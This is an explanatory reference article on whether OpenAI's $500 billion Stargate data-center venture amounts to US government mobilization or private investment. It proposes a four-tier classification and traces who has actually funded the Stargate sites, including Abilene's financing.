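# Is Stargate State Mobilization or Private Spending? How to Classify the $500 Billion AI Venture

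## What was announced in January 2025, and why its classification is disputed

Stargate is a venture to build data centers for artificial intelligence (AI) in the United States. OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, announced it on 21 January 2025 with SoftBank, a Japanese investment group, and Oracle, an American software and cloud computing company. A fourth investor, MGX, is an investment company run by the government of the United Arab Emirates, according to Sifted's *‘This must be a wake-up call for Europe’* (2025). The partners aimed to spend $500 billion over four years. They announced the venture at the White House, with President Donald Trump at the lectern. Observers have since disagreed about whether Stargate is a government effort or a very large private one.

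Stargate's classification matters most to people who check forecasts of rapid AI progress against events. Several of those forecasts include a shift in which a government goes from watching AI companies to mobilizing money, land and industry itself. That shift came in January 2025 if Stargate counts as state mobilization, but it may still lie ahead if Stargate was a private investment announced with the president in attendance.

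### The event and the promises

Trump (2025), in *Remarks on Artificial Intelligence Infrastructure Development and an Exchange With Reporters*, introduced Stargate as a new American company that would invest at least $500 billion and create over 100,000 jobs "almost immediately." It was his first full day back in office. Larry Ellison, Oracle's chairman and one of three executives who spoke after Trump, said the first data centers were already going up in Abilene, Texas, with ten buildings of half a million square feet each and ten more to follow. Masayoshi Son, who runs SoftBank, said the partners would start deploying $100 billion at once and aimed to reach $500 billion within four years, which he pointed out was within Trump's term. Son said he had promised Trump $100 billion of investment in December, Trump had told him to go for $200 billion, and now he was back with $500 billion.

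Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, predicted that Stargate would be the most important project of the era and told Trump that the partners could not do it without him. Ellison said much the same. Boak and Miller (2025), in *Trump holds first news conference, announcing major AI investment*, noted that all three executives credited Trump even though construction had already started and the plans dated back to 2024.

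The partners were more careful in writing. In OpenAI's *Announcing The Stargate Project* (2025), a joint statement with SoftBank, the new company "intends to invest" $500 billion, which is weaker than Trump's "will invest." OpenAI and SoftBank also set out who would do what:

- SoftBank has financial responsibility, and Son is chairman.
- OpenAI has operational responsibility, meaning that it runs the business from day to day.
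- Oracle and MGX join those two as the initial equity funders, who put in money in return for part of the company.
- Arm (which designs chips), Nvidia (which sells most of the chips used for AI), Microsoft, Oracle and OpenAI are the initial technology partners.

No US government agency has a role anywhere on that list.

Trump said he would "help a lot through emergency declarations," which let a president speed up or set aside some ordinary procedures, and would make it easy for the companies to generate electricity at their own sites. When a reporter asked whether he would rescind President Joe Biden's order opening federal land to data centers, he said no, because he liked the idea. Biden had signed that order, which covered Defense and Energy department sites, only a week before leaving office, as Just Security's *What Just Happened* recounts. But Sullivan (2025), in *The Oval Office ‘Stargate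 Project’ reveal was just more tech industry genuflecting*, pointed out that Trump pledged neither federal funding nor tax breaks.

Elon Musk, who owns a rival AI company and was then working for Trump, immediately questioned whether the companies could fund the venture. He wrote that the partners "don't actually have the money" and that SoftBank had secured well under $10 billion. Altman replied that this was wrong, according to CBS News' *Trump announces up to $500 billion in private sector AI infrastructure investment* (2025). Neither suggested that the Treasury would cover any shortfall.

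### What the money would buy

A data center is a building or group of buildings full of computers, with the power supply and cooling that keep them running. In an AI data center, most of the computers hold specialized chips that carry out huge numbers of calculations in parallel. Companies use these chips to train AI models and then run the finished models for customers.

People in the industry give the size of these sites in watts because floor area is a poor measure of how much computing a site can do, and chip counts go out of date with each new generation. Power is also often the hardest thing to get. Ten days after the announcement, OpenAI invited proposals from potential partners, focusing on land and power. Nvidia's H100, for several years the standard AI chip, draws 700 watts, a figure that Situational Awareness' *Racing to the Trillion-Dollar Cluster* uses to estimate the power needs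 of future sites. A gigawatt is a billion watts, about the output of one large nuclear reactor. That is enough for 1.4 million H100s, though the real number is a good deal lower because cooling, networking and storage need power too. OpenAI has since described the $500 billion plan as 10 gigawatts, or $50 billion per gigawatt.

Stargate was set up as a joint venture, a company that several other companies own together. The owners contribute money or expertise, share control, and divide the gains and losses on terms they negotiate. A joint venture can also borrow. Axios' *How is Stargate's $500B getting funded?* reported that SoftBank was responsible for raising debt to cover part of the first $100 billion, so the money that was to start flowing "immediately" was not all cash that the four partners had on hand.

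The name Stargate now refers to two things, and a claim about one may not hold for the other. Stargate LLC is the joint venture announced in January 2025. The Stargate program is OpenAI's wider set of data center projects, many of which other companies own and finance.

### Why a tally asks who pays

A takeoff scenario describes or models how AI might move quickly from its present abilities to ones far beyond those of humans. Some scenarios include numbers that can be checked later. AI 2027's *Compute Forecast*, for example, projects that the world's stock of AI computing power will grow tenfold between March 2025 and December 2027, to the equivalent of 100 million H100 chips. Others focus more on politics. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher who wrote the Situational Awareness essays, expects companies to build toward a single cluster of chips costing about a trillion dollars.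 He also expects the national security state to step in. *An AI Manhattan Project is Not Inevitable*, a reply to him, summarizes this second prediction as the government taking over AI research and the major data centers and locking down their secrets in a race against China.

A tally is a running record that compares actual spending and policy with what AI scenarios predicted. Recording who pays, as well as how much, is useful because a government can do things with an AI program that investors cannot or will not do, even though a chip works the same way whoever buys it.

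A state that believes its security is at stake can keep spending when the returns look poor for much longer than private investors can. The largest companies are getting closer to their limit. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI computing, estimated in its 2026 overview *AI data centers* that the combined capital spending of Microsoft, Amazon, Alphabet, Meta and Oracle would overtake the cash from their operations in the third quarter of that year. Past that point, they have to draw down savings or borrow, and lenders can refuse.

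A government can also merge rivals, which this reference calls consolidation. In the AI 2027 forecast, the two or three largest AI developers each use 15 to 20% of the world's AI computing power. A state that forced three such companies into one project would control about half of the total without buying new chips. None of the three could reach that share as quickly through private spending, however much it spent.

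*America's Superintelligence Project* (2025) makes the security case for a larger government role. It says that frontier AI research is vulnerable to espionage and sabotage, and that the Chinese Communist Party has almost certainly penetrated all the leading American labs. A government could classify the work and vet the staff, but this secrecy would probably also cut off much of the public information that a tally depends on.

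So a tally that records private spending as state spending also puts a turning point on the wrong date. Someone who reads "state mobilization, January 2025" will expect mergers and secrecy to follow, and will conclude that events are running ahead of a scenario that places the government's entry later. But someone who classifies Stargate as private business and never revisits that classification could miss the government's entry when it comes.

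Stargate's size does not determine whether it is state mobilization or private spending, because two efforts can take the same share of the economy and have entirely different people in charge. The Manhattan Project, the US government's wartime program to build the atomic bomb, cost 0.4% of GDP at its peak, according to Epoch AI's *How big could an AI Manhattan Project get?*. Stargate's stated goal averages $125 billion a year, which is also roughly 0.4% of the US GDP of about $30 trillion.

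### Two readings from the first week

Comparisons with the Manhattan Project began on the day itself, with BGR's *New $500 Billion Stargate Initiative Is Basically The Manhattan Project For AI*. Two days later an industry analyst firm called the plan comparable in scale to the wartime program, in Counterpoint Research's *“AI Project Manhattan” is Born as US President Trump Takes Office* (2025). Samuel Hammond, an economist who writes on AI policy, put the cost at more than ten times the Manhattan Project's budget. (That compares total dollars. The share of GDP gives a much less dramatic ratio, because the economy has grown so much.)

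Some of these writers meant only that Stargate was enormous and ambitious. BGR, for example, made the comparison while correctly listing the private funders. Others believed that Washington was paying. The market research firm TBR wrongly wrote in *The Stargate Project* that Trump had approved funding for the venture and that the US government was giving it "significant financial backing." It also mistook Musk's jibe about the partners' money for one about the government's. In Europe, Sifted reported calls for the EU to match "the US government's" $500 billion plan, and the German research institute ZEW presented Stargate as a public-private partnership in *Stargate Is No Reason to Bury Our Heads in the Sand*.

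The confusion is understandable because the president announced Stargate, and OpenAI and SoftBank wrote that it would provide "a strategic capability to protect the national security of America and its allies." An actual government-led project was also under discussion. In late 2024, the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, had formally recommended a "Manhattan Project" for AI.

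Others saw the same event as a private deal. CBS News put "private sector" in its headline, and Nolan (2025), in *What is the ‘Stargate’ AI project?*, described the first $100 billion as private capital. Goldman (2025), in *OpenAI’s Stargate may be tech’s biggest gamble ever*, contrasted Stargate with the Manhattan Project, which was backed by government, not business. Sullivan thought the event was "choreographed to look like a public-private partnership" but was not one. Abhishek Nagaraj, a business professor at Berkeley, told him that it was no different from a big company deciding to build a factory in the United States. Axios added that the money would probably have been invested whoever was president.

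Zvi Mowshowitz collected several similar reactions in *Stargate AI-1*, a newsletter written at the time. Daniel Eth wrote that Trump had announced the plan but "neither developed nor is funding it," and Jamie Bernardi wrote that the money was not coming from the US government. Haydn Belfield instead objected to the idea that Stargate was the only effort of its kind, a Manhattan or Apollo project for AI, when Microsoft alone was going to spend $80 billion on data centers that year.

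Mowshowitz agreed that the funds were private but thought the president still mattered. He argued that building AI infrastructure in America takes demand, money and permission, and that before Trump the companies had been sure of only the first two. On this view, a government can matter a great deal to a project it doesn't pay for, which may be part of why the vaguer label has lasted. Goldman (2025) observed in *OpenAI, Oracle, and SoftBank expand Stargate with five new AI data centers* that in September 2025 people were still touting Stargate as a public-private partnership with the Trump administration.

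### Four categories

"Public or private?" is a poor question to put to a case like this. A government that waives a permit rule, one that guarantees a loan and one that gives the orders are all involved, and "partnership" fits every one of them. The rest of this reference uses four categories instead, in order of how deeply the government is involved:

- **Endorsed:** the government praises a project and does nothing else for it.
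- **Facilitated:** the government eases a project with permits, land or rules, while others carry the cost and the risk.
- **State-backed:** the government carries a material share of the cost or risk, for example through grants, loans or guarantees.
- **Mobilized:** the government directs the project.

"Government" here means the US government. MGX complicates this a little because its money comes from a state, but an Emirati fund buying a stake in an American company is not US state mobilization. A project can also change category over time, and different Stargate campuses can belong in different categories, so every classification should specify its date and which part of Stargate it covers.

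## What takeoff scenarios mean by state mobilization

The thresholds between the four categories should come from the takeoff scenarios that a tally is used to check, but these scenarios differ on what a government does when it mobilizes. In one, Congress pays for nearly everything. In another, the government takes control of the leading company step by step while the company keeps buying its own chips. One of the best-known models of takeoff includes a surge in spending but doesn't include a government.

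### A definition with three parts

Epoch AI offers the most explicit definition. Its July 2025 estimate of how big an "AI Manhattan Project" could get lists three features:

1. The US government starts the project.
2. The project pools the AI resources of private companies, such as their chips.
3. Total investment in computing reaches a share of GDP similar to that of the Manhattan Project or the Apollo moon program at its peak.

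Spending on the Manhattan Project peaked at 0.4% of GDP, equivalent to about $122 billion a year in today's economy. NASA received about 0.8% of GDP at the peak of Apollo, equivalent to $244 billion.

The first two features require a government to act, but the third concerns only total investment, whoever makes it. Epoch AI also left open how far the project would rely on private companies. A project that Washington started and merged could therefore meet the definition even if shareholders paid for all the chips.

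### What money adds and what merging adds

Epoch AI estimated that such a project could complete a training run of 2e29 FLOP (a 2 followed by 29 zeros) by the end of 2027. A training run is the weeks or months in which AI chips process data to produce a new model. A FLOP, or floating-point operation, is a single addition or multiplication, and researchers use the number of FLOP in a training run as a rough measure of the model's scale. GPT-4, which OpenAI released in 2023, took about 2e25 FLOP. Grok 3, from Elon Musk's company xAI, took about 4e26 and was the largest model when Epoch AI wrote. The estimate for a national project is about 10,000 times the figure for GPT-4 and 500 times the figure for Grok 3.

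There are two routes to that number. The first starts from an Apollo-sized budget of $244 billion a year for three years:

- About 80% of the money goes on hardware.
- A dollar of hardware buys 22 billion FLOP per second in the first year, and 30% more in each year after that. Three years of purchases then come to about 1.7e22 FLOP per second.
- The chips run for 100 days at 40% of their theoretical speed, using a less precise kind of arithmetic that doubles their output. The result is 1.2e29 FLOP.

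The second route doesn't involve a government budget. Epoch AI projected Nvidia's sales to American buyers and found that those buyers would own the equivalent of about 27 million H100 chips, at an average hardware cost of around $230 billion a year. Using all of those chips for one 100-day training run would give about 3e29 FLOP. The headline figure is between the two results.

So companies were already on course to buy about as much hardware as an Apollo-sized program could. A Manhattan-sized budget would have paid for only about half of that hardware. In this calculation, money alone hardly speeds anything up unless it adds to what the companies spend.

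Epoch AI estimated that a national project could put the US about two years ahead of the existing trend. Pooling the companies' chips would account for about one of those years, because it would give the largest project four to five times as much computing power, and the amount used in the largest training runs had been growing about fourfold a year. The rest of the gain seems to come from central control of the chips, mainly the ability to put nearly all of them on a single run and find the power for it.

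A government could solve the power problem in ways a company can't. A run of this size at one site would need about 7.4 gigawatts, more than New York City uses on average, and power plants of over 3 gigawatts have usually taken about five years to build. But the Defense Production Act lets a president put national defense orders ahead of everyone else's. Officials could use it to get generating equipment before other buyers or to requisition output from existing plants. One of Epoch AI's two example sites was Abilene, Stargate's first campus. Raising the 3.4 gigawatts then planned there to 7.4 would have taken around 2% of Texas's generating capacity. Trump's offer in January 2025 to make on-site generation easier was much milder than these measures.

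All of this assumes ample money and political support, and Epoch AI did not predict that the project would happen. A war over Taiwan might prompt such a project, but it would also make it harder for Nvidia to supply the chips. Very large training runs need smaller trial runs first, which take time no matter how many chips a government has seized.

### Who pays for the buildout

In "IV. The Project", a chapter of his June 2024 essay series *Situational Awareness*, Aschenbrenner expects Congress to appropriate trillions of dollars for chips and power. He knows this sounds unlikely and points to the spring of 2020, when officials went from dismissing Covid to appropriating more than 10% of GDP within weeks. Even one trillion dollars a year would be over 3% of US GDP, about four times the share spent on Apollo.

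In AI 2027, companies pay for at least the data centers. AI 2027's *Compute Forecast* projects that worldwide spending on AI data centers will rise from $400 billion in 2025 to $600 billion in 2026 and $1 trillion in 2027. Its list of future chip owners, which is meant to be exhaustive, includes Microsoft, Google, Amazon, China's four largest internet companies and "rest of the world," but has no separate entry for the US government. The leading AI developer spends about $90 billion to acquire roughly 6% of the world's AI computing power and rents the rest of what it needs. Spending of $1 trillion in a year would fit this forecast, so it would not show whether a state had mobilized.

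Tom Davidson's compute-centric model, which he published in 2023 while at the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, treats government and private investment in AI the same way. It estimates how long AI would take to go from automating a fifth of the economy's cognitive tasks to automating all of them, which depends partly on investment. In the model, the share of world output spent on AI chips and research grows fairly slowly until AI can do enough valuable work to get investors' attention. After this "wake-up," the share climbs much faster until it reaches a ceiling.

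This causes some confusion because people use the same word for governments. Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing AI 2027*, a summary by one of the scenario's co-authors, has the US government "wake up" in early 2027. Someone could reasonably count the data center boom of 2025 and 2026 as a wake-up in Davidson's sense, but it would be a mistake to count it as one in a scenario where the term refers to the government.

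### How control changes hands

AI 2027 has the more detailed account of how a government might take charge of AI without buying the chips. Its leading American company is a fictional one called OpenBrain, and the government gets closer to it in stages:

- **Late 2026:** The Defense Department starts buying a good deal more from OpenBrain for cyber operations, data analysis and research, though its own procurement process slows things down.
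- **February 2027:** Someone in the cabinet suggests nationalizing the company. The president's advisers, who come from the tech industry, object, and he settles for adding security requirements to the defense contract. After China steals OpenBrain's newest model, the White House puts military and intelligence staff on the company's security team.
- **May 2027:** Under the contract, everyone who works on the models now has to get a security clearance. OpenBrain sidelines or fires some of those the government is unlikely to trust.
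- **August 2027:** The White House draws up a plan to take the data centers of trailing companies under the Defense Production Act and give them to OpenBrain. This would raise its share of the world's AI computing power from 20% to 50%.
- **October 2027:** The government expands the contract again to create an Oversight Committee, on which officials and executives manage the company together. The White House considers replacing the chief executive but backs off after employees protest.

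The story then splits into two endings. In the slower one, the president uses the Defense Production Act to shut down the trailing companies' projects and sell most of their chips to OpenBrain. AI 2027 summarizes this by saying that the US "combines its leading AI projects." The sale suggests that even then OpenBrain is still paying for the chips.

The most natural date for mobilization in this scenario is October 2027, when officials first share in running OpenBrain. In late 2026 the Defense Department is only a large customer, and the August 2027 plan has not yet been carried out. The October date is about ten months after the first big contracts. Even then, the first of Epoch AI's three features is missing, because the government did not start OpenBrain.

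China's government mobilizes much more directly in the same scenario. In mid-2026 it begins to nationalize AI research, puts the best researchers under one company, and sends over 80% of new chips to a single secure site beside a nuclear power plant. AI 2027 gives China only 10 to 12% of the world's AI computing power and calls centralization China's only advantage over the United States.

Aschenbrenner's Project falls somewhere between the two. The leading labs merge "voluntarily" (the quotation marks are his), and a few hundred researchers move to a secure location. He says this needn't be literal nationalization. The Defense Department might deal with the labs as it deals with Boeing or Lockheed Martin, perhaps through a joint venture between the big cloud companies, the AI labs and the government. Situational Awareness calls the outcome "functionally a project of the national security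 state," and Aschenbrenner expects it to be under way sometime between late 2026 and 2028.

Stargate LLC looks a bit like the joint venture Aschenbrenner described, with a cloud company and an AI lab among its owners, but the government is not a partner. His reasons for including the government had little to do with money. He thought private labs couldn't keep their models from Chinese spies and that no chief executive should have sole command of something so powerful, and a joint venture without the government addresses neither concern.

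### Why size cannot be the test

Private companies have already reached the Manhattan Project's and Apollo program's shares of GDP without any of this. Understanding AI (2025), a newsletter, puts the combined capital spending of Amazon, Meta, Microsoft, Alphabet and Oracle at $241 billion for 2024, or 0.82% of US GDP. The share was 1.28% in the second quarter of 2025. These figures cover all of the companies' capital spending, including data centers in other countries and Amazon's warehouses, so they overstate AI spending in the United States.

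A narrower measure gives a lower figure for AI. According to Epoch AI, investment in data centers, computing hardware and networking equipment was 1.4% of US GDP in the first quarter of 2026, double the earlier 0.7%. Some of this is ordinary business computing. For hardware, Epoch AI credits AI only with growth above the 2015 to 2022 trend, which is reasonable but could miss cases where companies cut other computing to pay for AI. By that logic, the AI boom accounts for roughly the increase, or about 0.7% of GDP, which is well above the Manhattan Project's share and just below Apollo's.

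It has probably passed Apollo since then. Epoch AI found that the five companies' capital spending was growing by about 70% a year, and at that rate AI's share would have reached 0.8% by the middle of 2026. Goldman Sachs's estimates are higher, at 1.8% of US GDP for all of 2026 and 2.5% for 2027.

Size alone does not make a national project. If it did, the competing US companies now investing in AI would already count as one, even though they have no common plan. Earlier investment booms would count too, since Goldman Sachs estimates that investment in previous general-purpose technologies peaked at 2 to 5% of GDP.

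Size can also miss a mobilization that does happen, because a forced merger might not change total spending at all. And an Apollo-sized federal budget would now add less than half to what Goldman Sachs thinks companies are spending already, so even a very expensive government program could be hard to pick out from the total. Spending is still worth recording, because it is the right thing to compare with Davidson's wake-up or with the trillion dollars in the *Compute Forecast*. (Stargate's own share of GDP is one more number of this kind.)

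### Six questions

The scenarios differ in who starts the effort, who funds it, who runs it and whether rivals survive as separate companies. Those are four questions to ask about a project. Two more are whether the government offers guarantees and whether it uses compulsion, which are separate from funding because a government can do either without spending much.

**Who started it?** It helps to know who drew up the plan, chose the partners and first committed money, but the answer is a weak test of state mobilization. OpenBrain started as a private company and ended up under joint management. A government can also start work on a technology years before it mobilizes. The US government set up a uranium committee in 1939, but Situational Awareness recounts that Enrico Fermi got only $6,000 for his research and that the full-scale effort behind the Manhattan Project didn't begin until December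 1941.

**Who pays?** Government support includes grants, share purchases, and whatever the project saves through tax relief and discounted land. If the government buys AI services at the market price, it is only a customer. The categories also need a threshold for a "material" share of the cost. Any exact number is a convention, but a tenth seems about right. Big construction projects often overrun by more than that, so owners who lost a smaller subsidy could probably carry on. A tenth is $50 billion for Stargate's full $500 billion, and $5 billion for a one-gigawatt campus at the venture's own prices.

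**Who bears the losses?** A guarantee can cost the government nothing at first but a great deal later. If the Treasury guarantees a $10 billion loan and the borrower fails, taxpayers owe the lenders whatever the lenders can't recover. So the full guaranteed amount should count from the day of the promise, with the same threshold of a tenth. The promise has to be in a law or a contract. An expectation that Washington would rescue a large enough AI company doesn't count, even if many people share it. This question matters more as companies run short of their own cash. Epoch AI put the growth of the big five's operating cash flow at only about 23% a year, a third of the growth rate of their capital spending.

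**Who directs it?** A government directs a project if it can tell the owners what they must do, such as where to build, how fast, or whom to serve, even if they would rather not. The power to block a project or restrict its owners is not enough, because almost any government, down to a county planning board, can stop a data center by refusing a permit.

**Can the government compel anyone to take part?** In one sense, it always can. *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project* (2025), which considers how a government might run the development of artificial general intelligence (AI that can match people in all areas), notes that the Defense Production Act already lets the executive force companies to accept contracts it deems necessary for national defense. The act also lets it control the distribution of materials. But Epoch AI counts over 100 uses of the act during the Covid pandemic,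 so a single priority order for electrical transformers would be weak evidence of state mobilization. The test is whether officials have made companies join or serve the project by using such powers or threatening to. *What the Defense Production Act Can and Can't Do to Anthropic* (Rozenshtein, 2026) discusses one such threat against a competitor of OpenAI.

**Has the government consolidated rivals?** Only a merger that officials bring about counts here, because markets also concentrate on their own. Five companies owned 71% of the world's AI computing power at the end of 2025, up from 63% in early 2024, according to Epoch AI, and they increased their share by buying chips. A merger led by officials may be harder than AI 2027 suggests. In a later scenario, AI Futures Project's *What Happens When Superhuman AIs Compete for Control?* (2026), OpenBrain has two rivals only a month behind. A president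 would then have to choose among near equals, and the companies not chosen would have strong arguments and good lobbyists.

The answers lead to the four categories as follows.

| Question | Endorsed | Facilitated | State-backed | Mobilized |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who started it? | Companies | Companies | Usually companies | Either |
| Who pays? | Companies | Companies, for over nine-tenths | Government, for a tenth or more (or see next row) | Often government |
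| Who bears the losses? | Investors and lenders | Investors and lenders, for over nine-tenths | Government, for a tenth or more (or see previous row) | Often government |
| Who directs it? | Owners | Owners | Owners, within the terms of the aid | Government, alone or jointly with the owners |
| Can the government compel anyone to take part? | Not in practice | Not in practice | Not in practice | Yes |
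| Has it consolidated rivals? | No | No | No | Sometimes |

Endorsed and facilitated projects get nearly the same answers, but a facilitated project has used a specific official act, such as a lease of federal land at market rent. A speech at the White House isn't enough. If the rent is low enough, the discount could take the project over the next threshold.

A project moves from facilitated to state-backed if it reaches a tenth on either the second or the third question. It moves from state-backed to mobilized only if the government directs it. A government that owned a fifth of a data center company but never told it what to do would be backing it, however much it invested. Mobilization also requires some compulsion and public resources on a large scale. AI 2027 illustrates that these resources can be security staff, requisitioned power or somebody else's data centers instead of cash. Only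 a national project requires consolidation, because it is by definition a single effort.

### Could a government mobilize by contract?

One objection is that these questions fit only a 1940s-style mobilization. A modern government could use contracts, tax breaks and fast permits to get companies to do what it wanted voluntarily, without ever seizing a data center or issuing an order. A test that requires compulsion would miss this kind of mobilization. The scenarios partly support this objection. Aschenbrenner expects something like defense contracting, and Astral Codex Ten describes a "defense-contractor-like relationship" that stops short of full nationalization.

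But contractors did much of the work in the old mobilizations too. Situational Awareness points out that Boeing built the B-29 bomber, whose program cost more than the Manhattan Project. Washington Examiner's *We need an Operation Warp Speed for AI* grants that private companies were integral to uranium enrichment and the lunar module, but argues that those projects were different because the government planned, scheduled and coordinated them. None of the six questions is about who owns the factory or employs the engineers. A contract counts as direction if officials specify the product and the timetable and pay for it, but a tax break that any company can claim for building whatever it likes does not.

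A modern mobilization would therefore show in the terms of the contracts, especially in changes to them. In AI 2027, the same defense contract begins as an ordinary purchase, then adds security rules and clearances, and ends with officials helping to run the company. Each amendment would change the answer to at least one of the classification questions. Even without government direction, incentives could become so generous that no company would refuse them, but the government would then be covering well over a tenth of the cost, and the project would count as state-backed.

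Agreements that outsiders cannot read are harder to classify. The terms of a defense contract may be secret, and a company that gives in to pressure applied in private has an incentive to call its decision voluntary. The six questions would still have right answers, but anyone keeping a tally might not learn them until months or years later.

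## Who has paid for Stargate so far

Companies, investors and banks have paid for the data centers that now carry the Stargate name, and the joint venture that Trump introduced at the White House seems to have paid for none of them. Oracle probably has the largest bill, because it buys most of the chips and rents them to OpenAI. The headline numbers obscure this because they combine the joint venture with OpenAI's wider program and don't separate goals, contracts and payments. Here, a sum is "announced" if someone has stated it as a goal, "committed" once a contract or loan binds someone to pay it, and "spent" once it has been paid.

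### What became of the joint venture

Safra Catz, then Oracle's chief executive, told investors in June 2025 that Stargate LLC hadn't formed yet, Asianet Newsable reported. A month later, the Wall Street Journal found that the venture had not completed any data center deals. Gil contrasts this finding with January's promises in *OpenAI and Softbank’s $500 Billion Data Center Project Is Already Stumbling*. The plan to invest $100 billion immediately had shrunk to one small data center in Ohio by the end of the year, according to Wccftech's *The Half A Trillion Dollar Stargate AI Venture Is Now Falling Victim*.

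More than a year after the announcement, the company still had no staff and no data centers under development, according to reporting by The Information cited in The Decoder's *Stargate's $500 billion AI infrastructure project reportedly stalls over unresolved disputes*. The partners had argued over their responsibilities and how to structure the work. OpenAI then tried to build data centers on its own, but lenders would not put billions into a company with heavy losses and an unproven business model. So it went back to Oracle and SoftBank and made a separate deal with each.

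The lenders refused, and a federal guarantee would have answered their objection, so OpenAI evidently had none to offer at that point.

The Stargate name outlasted the original plan for a joint venture. SoftBank holds the trademark, but Wccftech noted that OpenAI was using it for sites in Abilene and Denton, Texas, that didn't involve SoftBank. heise online's *OpenAI, Oracle and Meta in the race for the largest gigawatt supercomputers* noted the same about the much larger set of sites that OpenAI and Oracle agreed on in July 2025. By September the partners were calling Stargate "OpenAI’s overarching AI infrastructure platform," which describes the Stargate program rather than the joint venture. OpenAI has also used the name abroad, but the totals below leave out foreign projects because the $500 billion goal is for the United States.

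### The first $52 billion

Two days after the White House event, The Information reported that SoftBank and OpenAI would each commit $19 billion and own 40% of Stargate, while Oracle and MGX would each commit $7 billion. The four funders' commitments total $52 billion, about half of the first $100 billion. The rest was to come from outside investors and lenders.

The partners probably never paid this $52 billion into the company, since a venture with no staff or projects has little use for it. In May 2025, almost a year into construction at Abilene, the Financial Times reported that Stargate had not invested in the site. In August, Bloomberg reported that the venture had raised no money toward the $500 billion. The partners may have covered some legal and planning costs, but these would be a tiny fraction of the total.

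SoftBank, OpenAI and Oracle have all spent money on Stargate data centers through other companies and contracts. Adding the $52 billion to those later sums would therefore probably count the same intended spending twice. The $52 billion belongs under "announced," even though the reports called it a commitment.

### Seven sites

SoftBank, OpenAI and Oracle jointly announced five new sites on 23 September 2025 (SoftBank, 2025). The partners said the sites brought Stargate to nearly 7 gigawatts of planned capacity and over $400 billion of investment over the next three years. They expected to secure the full $500 billion and 10 gigawatts by the end of 2025, "ahead of schedule."

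The January goal was to invest the money, but in September the partners were ahead of schedule to "secure" it, which meant lining up plans and contracts, a much easier task. The capacity figures were also imprecise. Three new Oracle sites and a possible 600-megawatt expansion near Abilene were to provide over 5.5 gigawatts, and two SoftBank sites another 1.5. Those alone add up to 7 gigawatts, yet the partners said their total of "nearly 7" also included the original Abilene campus and OpenAI's projects with the cloud company CoreWeave.

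OpenAI missed the year-end target of securing 10 gigawatts through Oracle and SoftBank, according to The Decoder. It turned to Amazon, Google and the chip companies AMD and Cerebras for more computing power.

The program did grow, though. Epoch AI's *OpenAI Stargate* (2026), a survey from April of that year, found seven US sites with over 9 gigawatts of planned capacity between them. The unnamed Midwest site from the September release turned out to be in Port Washington, Wisconsin, and OpenAI had added another in Michigan. (The campus in Pike County, Ohio, came later. Its financing includes credit support from Nvidia and Japanese funding, and a later section covers it.)

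| Site | Developer | Owner of the chips | Planned capacity | Latest status |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Abilene, Texas | Crusoe | Oracle | 1.2 GW | Running, and nearly complete in November 2026 |
| Shackelford County, Texas | Vantage | Oracle | 2.0 GW | Under construction, with the first chips due around the end of 2026 |
| Doña Ana County, New Mexico | STACK Infrastructure | Oracle | 2.2 GW | Under construction in September 2026 |
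| Milam County, Texas | SB Energy | SoftBank | 1.2 GW | Under construction in July 2026 |
| Port Washington, Wisconsin | Vantage | Oracle | 1.3 GW | Foundation work in early 2026 |
| Saline Township, Michigan | Related Digital | Oracle | 1.4 GW | Foundation work in early 2026 |
| Lordstown, Ohio | SoftBank and Foxconn | SoftBank | Under 0.3 GW | Cleared land in early 2026, but no visible data center construction |

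Only Abilene is running. Epoch AI's *OpenAI Stargate Abilene*, which has data to 1 November 2026, puts the campus at the equivalent of about a million H100 chips and 824 megawatts of IT power, which is the power the computers themselves use. The 1.2 gigawatts in the table is for the whole site, including cooling and lighting.

At Shackelford, the next site, workers began clearing land in August 2025, and Vantage plans ten buildings. Epoch AI's *OpenAI Stargate Shackelford* estimates that the first building will be fully operational in August 2027 and the last in November 2028. For the first building, Epoch AI took the February 2027 completion date in the developer's state filing and added six months for installation and testing. Oracle sounds more optimistic. In November 2026 it said it expected the handover of the first racks of Nvidia's new Vera Rubin chips within weeks. Both could be right,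 because racks can arrive in one hall before the rest of a building is ready.

The New Mexico site is the largest of the seven. Epoch AI's *OpenAI Stargate New Mexico* projects that it will hold the equivalent of about 5.1 million H100s by the end of 2028, five times what Abilene has now.

Two of the September promises did not hold up well. OpenAI had planned to expand Abilene to 2.1 gigawatts but decided to put that capacity elsewhere, and Microsoft took the adjacent land instead. Epoch AI puts Microsoft's share at 900 megawatts, while Lockwood, who keeps a public list of AI data centers, puts it at 700, on plots meant for six more buildings. At Lordstown, the partners said SoftBank had broken ground and would have a data center running in 2026. Satellite images from February 2026 showed some cleared land. The site is mainly a factory where SoftBank and Foxconn plan to make servers and other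 data center equipment, and Lordstown has since banned future data centers.

### What the sites cost

Epoch AI's cost estimates are well below the $50 billion per gigawatt that OpenAI's goal implies. Epoch AI puts the capital cost of Abilene at $31.2 billion and of Shackelford at $53.0 billion when complete, and its *OpenAI Stargate Milam* gives $32.5 billion for the Milam County campus. Each estimate works out to $26 to 27 billion per gigawatt of total site capacity. At that rate, all seven sites would cost roughly $250 billion, or half of the stated goal, for nearly all of the capacity.

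Some of the gap may arise because companies do not always say whether a gigawatt refers to the whole site or only to the computers. On Epoch AI's figures, 10 gigawatts for the computers alone would cost about $380 billion. OpenAI may also be counting operating costs, or replacement chips it will need before the end of the decade. Either way, $500 billion is a poor guide to what the current sites will cost to build.

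The amount spent is smaller still, by a wide margin. Abilene accounts for about $31 billion and the other campuses for some billions more. Most of those other campuses were only at foundations and steel frames during 2026, before the most expensive purchases. The program's total spending in the United States is probably between $31 billion and $100 billion. A steady pace toward $500 billion over four years would have required about $230 billion by early December 2026, a little under halfway through.

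### Abilene, layer by layer

Abilene is the best place to trace the money because the buildings are nearly finished and reporters have described most of the deals. Siegler, in *The Stargate Data Center Layer Cake*, put together accounts from the Financial Times and The Information in May 2025. From the ground up, the arrangement is as follows:

1. **Owners.** Crusoe, a data center developer, builds the campus and owns it with the investment firm Blue Owl Capital. Primary Digital Infrastructure, an investment fund, also has a stake. Crusoe and Blue Owl put in about $5 billion in cash.
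2. **Lender.** JPMorgan provided $9.6 billion in two loans, the larger of which was $7.1 billion. With the owners' cash, this makes up the roughly $15 billion for the eight buildings.
3. **Tenant.** Oracle leases the site from the owners for 15 years.
4. **Chip buyer.** Oracle also buys the Nvidia chips, at a reported cost of about $40 billion.
5. **User.** OpenAI rents the computing power from Oracle. Siegler suspected that it would pay the rent mainly with money SoftBank had invested in it.

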